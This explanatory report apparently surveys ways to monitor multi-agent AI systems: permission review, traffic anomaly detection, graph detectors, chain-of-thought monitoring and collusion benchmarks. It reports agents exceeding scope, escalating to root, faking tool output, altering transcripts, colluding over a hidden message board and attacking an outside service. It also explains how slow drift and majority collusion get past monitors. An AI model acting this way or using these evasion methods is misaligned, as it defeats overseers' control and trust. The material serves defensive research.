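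A reviewer may also be unable to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had explicitly requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer a short report of what changed. This gave the reviewer enough evidence to block both commands and raised the cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

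#### Would auto-review have caught the July attack?

OpenAI says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the incident runs it tested. OpenAI calls these retrospective experiments preliminary. The original runs had no auto-review, so the experiments can't show what the agents, which were unusually persistent, would have done after a refusal. OpenAI also does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged in them.

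Auto-review might still have missed the message board itself. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox or within permissions the agent already has. The agents could post notes with the credentials they already had, so they didn't need to ask for anything.

### Agents that act without asking

If an agent uses wider permissions without asking, there is no request to score. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested for a mild form of this by offering agents ordinary and privileged tools that could do the same job. When an ordinary tool for enrolling a student returned a temporary error, one agent switched to an administrative tool that bypassed every enrolment rule, without trying the other ordinary tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that agents chose unnecessarily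 privileged tools less often when they could see how much privilege each tool carried. But the information often only delayed the switch to a privileged tool, particularly after a tool had failed.

Training can reward an agent for widening its own permissions. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular update time through an interface that could not set one. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself full control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a positive reward.

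Problems of this kind contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to act beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within scope.

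The UK's AI Security Institute had found something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it thought the action harmless. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

Some agents stop when they are refused access. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small test of coding agents, Claude Code stopped and told the user in all 15 runs where a service refused it access. In another 15 runs, where the available route would have destroyed data, it never tried that route and asked a person in 11 of the runs.

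To find agents that don't ask for wider permissions, a monitor has to examine their actions. It can list every action outside an agent's original scope and look for an earlier grant that covers it. In the invoice system, a $7,400 payment with no matching approval is a violation even if the invoice is genuine. The monitor should also investigate tasks that succeed when they shouldn't have been possible, like the post with the altered time. These checks won't catch the agent that enrolled the student, because its operator had already given it the administrative tool. The operator would have to remove that tool and make the agent request it.

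## Learning normal traffic and flagging departures

An agent can misuse a permission it already has without requesting a new one or using a forbidden link. The misuse can still show in the traffic, for example if the agent sends far more messages than usual or starts writing about a different subject. To detect this, a detector has to learn what normal traffic looks like.

### Counting messages

Suppose the invoice system has become busier, and the coordinator now sends the mail agent an average of 40 messages a day. If messages arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard deviation is then √40, or about 6.3, so a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59 messages. A day with 70 messages raises an alert, but so does the last day of the month, when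 the clerk clears every outstanding invoice and the coordinator sends 75 messages.

The operator can avoid the month-end alert by comparing month-ends only with one another. If they average 72 messages, the threshold for those days is 72 + 3√72 ≈ 97. But a year has only 12 month-ends, so this baseline takes a long time to learn. A hijacked coordinator could also add 20 messages on an average month-end without raising an alert.

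The Poisson model may be wrong, because messages about the same invoice tend to arrive together. If every invoice produces four messages on this link, an average day's 40 messages come from 10 invoices, and the standard deviation is 4 × √10 ≈ 12.6 messages, twice the Poisson figure. The threshold of 59 would then cause a false alert on about one day in 12. Measuring the spread from the log is safer than calculating it from a formula.

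Even a correct model produces many false alerts when the operator tests many links. On one link with a Poisson average of 40 messages a day, the chance of 59 or more is about 0.29% a day, or about one false alert a year. With 1,000 such links, the operator should expect about three false alerts a day, and only one day in 18 would pass without any. Raising the threshold to 68 reduces the total to about one a month. But if traffic on a link then rose by half, to an average of 60, it would stay below the threshold on five days out of six, so the operator would learn of the rise later.

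### Growth too slow to notice

Workloads change, so many detectors re-estimate their baseline from recent data. Suppose a detector takes each week's baseline from the week before, and a hijacked coordinator increases its traffic to the mail agent by 5% a week. After 26 weeks the link carries 142 messages a day, about 3.6 times the original volume. But each week's average was at most 0.6 standard deviations above the previous week's, so the detector has raised only a few scattered alerts.

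A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) catches this by adding up small excesses over a fixed reference:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 40 − 4)

Here xₜ is the day's count, 40 is the original average, and 4 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The table shows the result if the operator sets the alarm at 32 and each day's count equals that week's average.

| Week | Messages a day | Threshold re-estimated weekly | Cumulative sum at end of week |
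|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 61.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 64.0 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 49.2 |

The sum passes 32 on the fourth day of the fourth week, when traffic has grown by 22%. It never comes near the re-estimated threshold.

The test works because the reference stays at 40, but this also makes it react to legitimate growth. If the company gains customers and receives 5% more invoices each week, the alarm goes off on the same day. Counting messages per invoice would remove that false alert, but it would also hide a coordinator processing fake invoices. Somebody has to find out why traffic grew before changing the reference.

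### Tracking how agents' answers change

The same difficulty arises when a detector tracks what agents say. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, monitored groups of agents in four steps:

1. At each point in time, the monitor puts the same questions to every agent. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
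2. The monitor measures how far apart the answers are for every pair of agents and times, and draws a map in which each agent at each time is a point.
3. It compares the map at different times and reduces the state of the whole system at each time to a single number.
4. It raises an alarm if that number is too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

In the main experiments, five agents running on GPT-4o mini held different parts of a database and learned the rest by questioning one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so agents had to update their answers to stay accurate. The monitor repeatedly raised false alarms during these updates when its reference period was fixed, but it raised few alarms when the period always covered the latest 200 steps.

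The researchers then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of its real answer, up to 75% of the time. The monitor raised several alarms in a row when the agent reached that rate within 10 steps. When the agent took 800 steps to reach it, the system stayed mostly within the monitor's limits, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

The mathematics explains why. The monitor scores each new value *S* as

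z = (S − average of recent values) / standard deviation of recent values

Adding the same amount to *S* and to all the recent values leaves *z* unchanged, so the monitor treats a shift as normal once it has lasted for the whole reference period. An attacker can also spread a fixed number of false answers over a longer time, making the change within any one period as small as they like. Helm and colleagues prove that such an attack exists if enough agents take part, but the proof assumes that normal values are independent and have a constant distribution, which they admit is not true even in their simulations. A cumulative-sum test with a moving reference has the same weakness. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and catch every slow attacker.

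They also simulated up to 100,000 agents, replacing the language model with simple rules. In one set of runs, 100 malicious agents spread the planted phrase to 57% of the others, and the monitor raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. When there were only 50 questions to discuss, a single malicious agent spread it to all the others. In systems of 1,000 agents or more, that takeover raised the number of alarms by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

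A short reference period also causes false alarms. A formula in the paper gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% a day for a detector that estimates the average and standard deviation from seven normal days and flags any day more than three standard deviations from that average. With a very long reference period, the rate is 0.27%. Across 1,000 links, the seven-day detector would raise about 31 false alerts a day, compared with about three for the long period.

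The method is not ready for live use. It draws the map from all points in time at once, including later ones, and an alarm does not show which agent caused the change.

### Scoring agents in a graph

Graph detectors try to identify the responsible agent. An embedding model turns each agent's messages into a vector, and the agents become points in a communication graph. A graph neural network then mixes each agent's vector with those of the agents that send it messages. After two rounds of mixing, an agent's vector also reflects agents two links away. The network then gives each agent a score.

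In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. It estimates the probability that each agent is under attack and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. In one test, agents connected in a chain and running on GPT-4o mini answered common-sense questions. Attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time in the first round. By the third, the rate was 45.9% without the defence and 27.5% with it. G-Safeguard apparently stopped the false information from spreading but did little about errors already present, some of which may have been ordinary mistakes.

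The main objection to this approach is that operators rarely have labelled attacks. *GroupGuard* (2026) points out that G-Safeguard needs a lot of data that is hard to label. A network trained on one kind of attack may also miss others.

Three older methods for finding odd points in graphs do without labelled attacks:

- DOMINANT compresses the agents' vectors and links, then tries to rebuild them. It rebuilds common patterns well, so a poor reconstruction gives an agent a high score.
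- PREM compares each agent with the agents it is connected to and scores the mismatch.
- TAM also looks for agents that resemble their neighbours too little. It removes links that seem out of place, so that an odd agent has less influence on the others' scores.

Comparing agents with their neighbours works poorly in the invoice system, where each of the four working agents has only one neighbour, the coordinator. If the coordinator were hijacked, all four might look out of place, unless they followed its orders, in which case none would.

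XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instead compares each agent with the average of the whole conversation. This simplified example uses invented vectors of two numbers and leaves out the graph network. Suppose the inbox agent's messages are at (1.0, 0.0), the records agent's at (0.9, 0.1), the mail agent's at (1.0, 0.2) and a hijacked payments agent's at (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.75, 0.30). The payments agent is 0.88 from the average, and the other three agents are between 0.25 and 0.39 from it.

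XG-Guard makes this comparison for whole messages and for single tokens, because a malicious instruction may take up only a few words of an otherwise normal message. Reviewers can also use the token scores to see which words caused the alert. Pan and colleagues train the network only on normal conversations. It learns to match each agent with the average of its own conversation and to distinguish it from the average of a different one. These mismatched pairs substitute for real attacks during training.

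BlindGuard also learns from normal behaviour. It describes each agent by its own messages, those of its neighbours and those of the whole group, and learns to distinguish normal agents from artificially corrupted ones.

### Simulating a message before it arrives

These detectors judge agents by what they have already written, so a payment may have gone through before the detectors react. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each message before the recipient acts on it. SAIGuard adds the message's vector to the recipient's state and uses a graph network to estimate how the effect would spread over several rounds. A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to rebuild the resulting states. If the reconstruction error is too large for any agent or for the system as a whole, SAIGuard blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it.

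The reason for checking the whole system comes from a pilot with six agents, in which an attack through a tool changed no single agent's state by more than 3.0% but changed the system's state by 51.8%. The larger figure may partly result from how the change was measured. If the system's state is a sum or an average of the agents' vectors, six changes of at most 3% can produce a 52% change only when those vectors largely cancel out, because the change is then divided by a small total.

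SAIGuard sets its threshold from the median error in normal runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × median distance from the median

In an invented example, five training errors are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. The median is 1.2 and the median distance from it is 0.1, so the median-based threshold is about 1.6. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be about 7.1, because the error of 5.0 inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. If an unnoticed attack had caused that error during training, only the median-based threshold would catch a repeat.

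Shi and colleagues compared all seven detectors on the same test. Each system had eight agents, three of them attackers, usually running on GPT-4o mini. The results are averages over four layouts: a chain, a tree, a star and a random graph. Attackers manipulated the agents' instructions in maths problems, their tools and their stored knowledge, or altered messages in transit between agents.

| Defence | Instructions | Tools | Stored knowledge | Altered messages | Average |
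|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| DOMINANT | 17.9% | 52.3% | 48.8% | 3.8% | 30.7% |
| TAM | 16.7% | 45.1% | 43.0% | 4.3% | 27.3% |
| PREM | 17.0% | 38.8% | 46.8% | 3.4% | 26.5% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 20.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

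The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The detectors designed for agents clearly beat the general graph methods. XG-Guard did slightly better than G-Safeguard without needing labelled attacks. SAIGuard did best, mostly because fewer attacks on stored knowledge succeeded against it. It was hardly better than XG-Guard against manipulated instructions.

The comparison measures how each defence responds to attacks as well as how well it detects them. SAIGuard replaces any malicious prompt it detects with a harmless one before the agent reads it, whereas the other defences isolate an agent that has already been misled. This difference also explains why agents completed more of their tasks with SAIGuard (89.8% on average) than with XG-Guard (80.1%). XG-Guard might do much better if it could also intervene before the agent reads the prompt.

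Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard detected attacks on stored knowledge with 98.4% precision and 99.0% recall. Without the simulation, precision was 95.2% and recall 96.7%, so most of the detection came from the other parts. They give no false-alarm rate, but the full system's results imply a rate of about 1% if three in eight of the messages tested were malicious, matching the share of attackers. At that rate, most alerts would be false in a system where attacks are rare.

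### LumiMAS on failures of many kinds

Solomon and colleagues report false alarms for LumiMAS. Its detector uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One processes data on how each agent ran, including its duration, token count and number of tool calls. Another processes vectors of the text the agents wrote. A third combines the compressed versions of both. The autoencoders are trained on normal runs, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something has gone wrong.

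The researchers collected more than 2,000 normal runs for each of seven applications. Each test set contained 200 runs, half normal and half with a failure. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o, which read each agent's input and output and judged whether anything was wrong. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Failure | LumiMAS recall | LumiMAS false alarms | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o false alarms |
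|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Made-up answers | 64.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
| Biased answers | 65.4% | 32.6% | 92.6% | 11.2% |
| Malicious user input (three attacks) | 84.2% | 23.8% | 90.3% | 49.2% |
| Malicious web page | 94.2% | 6.0% | 96.6% | 87.2% |
| Poisoned database | 60.8% | 65.4% | 89.0% | 29.6% |

LumiMAS did best on the malicious web page, which made agents follow one misleading link after another and so changed both how they ran and what they wrote. It did worse than chance on the poisoned database, although its text detector alone had a recall of 71.2% with 28.2% false alarms. This suggests that the data on how the agents ran added only noise, since false information doesn't necessarily make an agent slower or busier.

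The combined detector's false-alarm rate averaged 26.7% across the scenarios in the table, counting the three user-input attacks separately. At that rate, 1,000 normal runs would produce 267 false alarms. LumiMAS can pass its alerts to a language model that sorts them by type and discards those it classifies as harmless. This cut false alarms by about 60%, to roughly 107 in 1,000 runs. The detector itself takes less than a tenth of a second, so it could serve as a first filter.

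Solomon and colleagues trained the detector without labelled failures, but they used them to choose its alarm threshold, on a separate set of runs that was half failures. An operator with only normal runs would have to set the threshold another way and might get worse results. None of the failures involved agents colluding or delegating without permission, so the test gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch either.

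Changes to an application can make the baseline obsolete. Replacing a tool required retraining, but rewording a task while keeping its meaning similar usually did not. Retraining takes just over an hour of processor time, but the operator first needs enough new runs and some assurance that they are normal.

### What cloud providers offer

AWS advises operators to combine counts of messages between agents with other evidence. Its GuardDuty service looks for unusual calls to cloud services, such as an agent's first use of one, and AWS recommends matching these findings with the agents' coordination logs. The July attack supports this advice, since OpenAI's alert about identity calls became useful only after responders traced the calls to the responsible agents.

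The AWS guidance also suggests scheduled searches for loops and for instructions from unexpected sources. Falling scores on automated quality checks can give early warning of problems, such as a coordinator starting to choose odd tools. The individual steps are plausible, but AWS gives no recall or false-alarm rates for them and no evidence of how well they work together.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a more complete commercial detector with three layers. The first uses simple statistical and machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. The second reasons about those sessions and explains its verdict, and the third examines individual tool calls. This saves money because the expensive analysis covers only part of the traffic, but the later layers can't recover harmful sessions that the first one misses. If the first layer flagged 80% of harmful sessions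 and the later layers caught 90% of those, overall recall would be 72%.

The service analyses logs separately from the running agents, so it doesn't slow them down, but it can't stop an action before it happens. Customers have to request access, run their agents on Google's platform and record the full text of prompts and responses. The listed threats are tool misuse, privilege abuse, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and excessive resource use; collusion is not listed. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection figures, so a buyer would need to test the service on its own traffic.

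### When most of the group misbehaves

XG-Guard relies on most agents being honest. In the invented example, suppose the records and mail agents join the payments agent and their vectors move to (0.1, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9). The average is now (0.35, 0.65). The honest inbox agent is 0.92 from that average, while the other three are at most 0.35 from it, so the detector would isolate the inbox agent. If the inbox agent joined too, no agent would stand out.

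The published tests mostly do not cover this situation. Shi's systems had three attackers among eight agents, and *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which tests a detector based on models' internal activations, compromised at most 40% of the agents. On the July board, over 90% of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A detector that compared them with one another would have singled out the few that did not join. To flag the attackers, it would have needed to compare them with the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, or with their own earlier behaviour.

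A baseline built from earlier behaviour is reliable only if that behaviour was normal. By June, agents had been using OpenAI's package server as a message board for weeks, so a baseline collected then would have included their notes as normal activity.

Most test attacks are also artificial. *TAMAS* (2025) creates colluding agents by adding instructions to their system prompts. G-Safeguard's attackers had orders to spread false information, which tends to make their messages differ from everyone else's. Agents that choose to cooperate to finish a task may write much like honest ones. If the coordinator and the payments agent split a 9,600-dollar bill in two, their messages about an ordinary supplier rise from 40 to 42, which will not raise an alert.

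## Reading messages, reasoning and joint results

When the coordinator and the payments agent split a 9,600-dollar bill, they exchange two extra messages, and you can't tell why by counting messages. After the July attack, OpenAI found the same problem on a larger scale when it reviewed agents' reasoning from one of the training runs behind its research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during that run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI did not intend them to share, rose sharply. Noticing that change required looking at the messages, the reasoning behind them or what the agents achieved together, because the number of messages would have seemed normal.

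### Reading the messages

A language model can label messages between agents. It receives a message, a description of what the operator allows and a list of labels, and returns a label with a short reason. It can judge one message at a time or a whole exchange. Suppose the coordinator tells the payments agent, "Send 881 in two parts." This could be an ordinary instalment plan, but when read alongside the 9,600-dollar bill and the 5,000-dollar limit, it looks like a way to avoid the clerk's approval. Whole exchanges provide better evidence, but the model has to process more text for each label.

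Wijk and colleagues began sorting the messages on the July message board with fixed text rules instead of a model. These rules could sort most of the messages because agents usually put a word such as ASK or HOLD near the start.

| Category | Typical opening words | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|---:|
| Information and ideas | REPLY, NOTE, IDEA, URGENT | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | ASK, HELP, CHECK | 19,261 |
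| Results | RESULT, DONE, FAIL | 6,716 |
| Files | FILE, then numbered fragments | 5,161 |
| Coordination | ASSIGN, HOLD, VETO | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | Names of particular logging scripts | 3,115 |

The rules put about 93% of the 1.2 million entries into a category, and most of the rest were probably pieces of files. But the rules relied only on the label that an agent had chosen. When one agent asked whether a method for faking tool output could also fool the scorer, the rules counted the message as information because it began with URGENT. They also counted a REPLY accepting an assignment as information. The 3,810 coordination messages are the ones that agents labelled that way, and many others probably served the same purpose.

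About 87% of the entries were fragments of files, encoded as strings of characters that were unreadable on their own. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. Of the decoded files, 28 were in a format produced by the encryption program OpenSSL, so a reader would probably still need a key to understand them.

Wijk and colleagues used language models to work out what the messages were for. GPT-5.6 Sol summarised each context window (the text a model can take in at once) and picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to one of 56 topics. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Among messages the models rated very important, the share was 90%, so an overseer who weighted messages by their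 effect on readers would have seen the attack more clearly.

Terra could not reliably separate attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two groups. The dataset also held too many messages, about 110,000. The investigators think this was mostly because the models had counted messages that agents tried and failed to post.

They checked the text rules by sampling messages inside and outside each category, but did not have time to inspect every rule. They ran Terra at the last minute and did not see exactly what context it received. They published no error rates for these labels, so the sorting's precision and recall are unknown.

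#### What the models missed

The investigators also had Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deception, tampering and communication outside the main board. Sol rated each example from 1 to 5, and other agents followed up on the highest-rated ones and a random selection.

The search results depended heavily on the question asked. An early search for deception missed agents faking the output of their own tools. A later search specifically for tampering led to 96 transcripts with faked output but missed the faking done by the agent that founded the board. The search for other communication channels missed notes in the descriptive fields of stored entries, which the search for deleted messages later turned up by chance. The estimated share of agents interested in altering their transcripts also depended on the definition used. It was about 50% under the earlier,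 looser criteria and at least 20% under a narrow reading.

The search for agents that considered alerting a human also produced false alarms. Of its ten hits, between three and six were real, a precision of 30% to 60%.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. A monitor in the invoice system could make the same mistake and pass a split payment because the payments agent had agreed to it. The monitor should judge messages against the operator's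 rules, and the operator should test it on cases that people have labelled.

Reading at this depth costs about 300 dollars per transcript, so covering the 20,000 or more agents that OpenAI launched would have cost at least 6 million dollars. Running one search instead of twelve would cost far less, but most operators would still do better to run cheap rules over everything and send a model only the exchanges that look odd, plus a random sample of the others to find out what the rules miss.

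### Reading the chain of thought

Agents may leave their reasons out of the messages they write for one another, but those reasons often appear in the chain of thought. For example, the coordinator might reason that two payments of 4,800 dollars stay under the limit and so avoid a refusal. That reasoning would show why it chose two payments, which the messages leave unclear.

The July transcripts contain many such passages. One agent noticed traces of others on the package server and reasoned that this was important. Another wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. A third recognised that the attack was wrong but carried on: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A monitor could have raised an alert at any of these points, the first two of which came before the agent involved had done anything to Hugging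 Face.

OpenAI's monitors check the available reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round security controls. Before the incident, OpenAI used this monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents. It has since added evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Its published list of signs does not mention unauthorised communication between agents, but the escalation rules it is developing include coordination across agents or runs.

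#### The hindsight test

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak came about 60 hours after agents began posting on the rebuilt server. If OpenAI dates the breach from that leak, the monitor would have paged the team within about 37 hours of the first message.

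OpenAI ran this test itself, in hindsight, and does not describe its method or say how often the monitor would have flagged harmless runs. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have received about 200 false pages. False alarms are more likely in ExploitGym because even well-behaved agents reason about exploits extensively there. OpenAI also says that hindsight improved its recall when it reviewed old runs for this kind of behaviour. If the monitor benefited from that work, it may do better on the July agents than on agents that misbehave in some new way.

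A page might not have been enough anyway, because on 27 June staff had already found agents using a message board and let the run continue.

#### Why the reasoning was so easy to read

The July agents were unusually frank, and OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. One of them wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues looked for agents manipulating their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of this, though the same agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions.

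The investigators aren't sure why the agents ignored their own reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to consider who reads them. If so, agents could stop reasoning so openly. An agent that expects a monitor to read its reasoning has less reason to write down its plans, and training that penalised suspicious reasoning might teach agents to leave the suspicious parts out.

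A company that rents a model may also receive only a summary of its reasoning, or none, and then has to rely on the developer's monitoring. Even the investigators, who had the full reasoning, estimate that container resets erased the records of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

### Measuring who gains

Agents can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and any monitor that relies on reading would miss them. Their joint results are harder to hide, provided the operator knows what a good result would have been.

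Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a test on this idea. A team of agents gets a task with a numerical score for the whole group. The agents discuss it for several rounds, and then each chooses its actions. The group score is a sum of known parts, so the researchers can calculate what would have happened if any agent had chosen differently. They use three main quantities:

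- Overall regret is the best available group score minus the actual one.
- An agent's own regret is the best score it could have had by changing only its own choice, minus the score it got.
- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive value means that the suspects did better for themselves than the others did.

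#### A three-agent example

Suppose three agents in the invoice system each take one of four spare jobs. The table shows invented scores for each agent. If two agents choose the same job, both score nothing.

| Agent | Disputes | Reminders | Statements | Archiving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Mail | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Records | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

In the best plan, records handles disputes, mail sends reminders and payments prepares statements, for a total of 10 + 7 + 6 = 23.

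Suppose the payments and mail agents collude. Payments takes the disputes, mail keeps the reminders, and they tell the records agent that the statements are already done. Records believes them and does the archiving. The total is 8 + 7 + 3 = 18, so overall regret is 5. Neither colluder could have scored more by switching jobs, so their regret is zero. Records could have scored 6 on the statements instead of 3, so its regret is 3, and the coalition advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

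If the records agent recognizes the lie and does the statements, the total is 21 and overall regret is 2. But no agent can improve its score by changing only its own job, so the coalition advantage is zero, even though the colluders still have 15 points instead of 13 and the records agent has 6 instead of 10. Coalition advantage can therefore miss a group that takes the best work first. Overall regret shows the loss but doesn't identify which agents caused it.

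#### Specified and observed collusion

Nakamura and colleagues use a weight, λ, for how far an agent pursues the coalition's goal instead of the common one:

value = (1 − λ) × group score + λ × coalition's goal

If the coalition's goal is its members' combined points, the best plan in the example is worth 23 − 10λ to the colluders. Taking the disputes and leaving the statements to records is worth 21 − 6λ, so they prefer this second plan when λ exceeds 0.5.

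The specified λ describes what the agents' prompts tell them to pursue, and the observed λ (the paper calls it "empirical") describes what they appear to pursue. Collusion is unprompted when the specified λ is zero but the observed λ is positive, and only attempted when the prompts call for collusion but the observed λ is near zero. The researchers also found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often chose actions that did not serve the plan.

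The researchers infer the observed λ from the regret figures and from the score GPT-5.4 gives the conversation, on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5.

They checked this judge against three people who each rated 36 transcripts. The judge's ranking matched the human consensus fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Agreement was weaker on two more detailed questions about manipulation, with taus of 0.37 and 0.42. The judge did not differ significantly from a single human rater, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a real difference.

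### What Colosseum found

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that the two should collude. They compared these runs with runs that had no private channel, across 19 models. In another version, they told the pair to maximise its joint score.

| Change from runs without a private channel | Not told to collude | Told to maximise joint score |
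|---|---:|---:|
| Models with higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel raises coalition advantage. If the channel made no difference, 11 or more models would still show an increase about one time in three. In the paper's own statistical test, the average change in coalition advantage was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.52 to 1.19). The average judge score rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). According to the abstract, most models "exhibit a propensity to collude", but across models the evidence for this comes from what agents wrote rather than what they gained.

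Even the agents' messages are ambiguous. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would. A private channel also gives agents more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of secrecy.

The private channel did raise coalition advantage for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) across 50 pairs of runs. The researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result needs repeating.

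Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage. Agents running on Kimi K2 failed to profit when told to collude, even when they could act first and had better options. These results are somewhat reassuring, but these models are well behind the ones now in use, and the agents on the July board readily acted on what they discussed.

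#### Layout and persuasion

In another experiment, agents in a simulated software team divided up tickets. The colluders tried to influence the others with bad advice that sounded helpful, false claims of authority or offers to trade favours. The table shows the colluders' average regret, so a lower figure means they did better.

| Model | Layout | No persuasion | Bad advice | False authority | Favours |
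|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Star | 6.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | All connected | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Random | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Star | 8.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | All connected | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Random | 3.6 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Star | 7.1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | All connected | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
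| Kimi K2 | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally helps colluders, but their figures support this mainly for the star layout, in which one agent sits in the middle, like the coordinator in the invoice system. Persuasion lowered the colluders' regret in seven of nine comparisons in that layout, and in three of nine in each of the others. Claims of authority and offers of favours sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same ticket. Each figure averages only five runs, and single runs varied widely, so the differences between individual cells may be due to chance.

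#### Harm without a visible loss

A coalition's power depends on who belongs to it. In a simulated hospital network, one agent controlled supplies that every department needed. Coalitions that included this agent could pursue their own goals while overall regret stayed at 0.04–0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, no worse than in honest runs, so an operator who watched only the group's performance would not have noticed them. Coalitions of ordinary departments usually achieved less.

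Coalition advantage has the opposite weakness when colluders sacrifice themselves, because it measures who gained and they appear to have lost. Some hospital coalitions were told to damage the common result even if it hurt them. Those that included the supply agent raised overall regret to 0.16–0.3 and also did worse themselves. Similarly, agents on the July board volunteered, without any such instruction, for experiments that could ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

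Colosseum also needs a score for the group's work, a way to credit each agent, and a list of suspects. The list is a problem in large systems, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Colosseum's tasks each involve a single round of decisions, so they don't show how well the method would work on jobs where the benefit arrives days later.

### Testing behaviour alone

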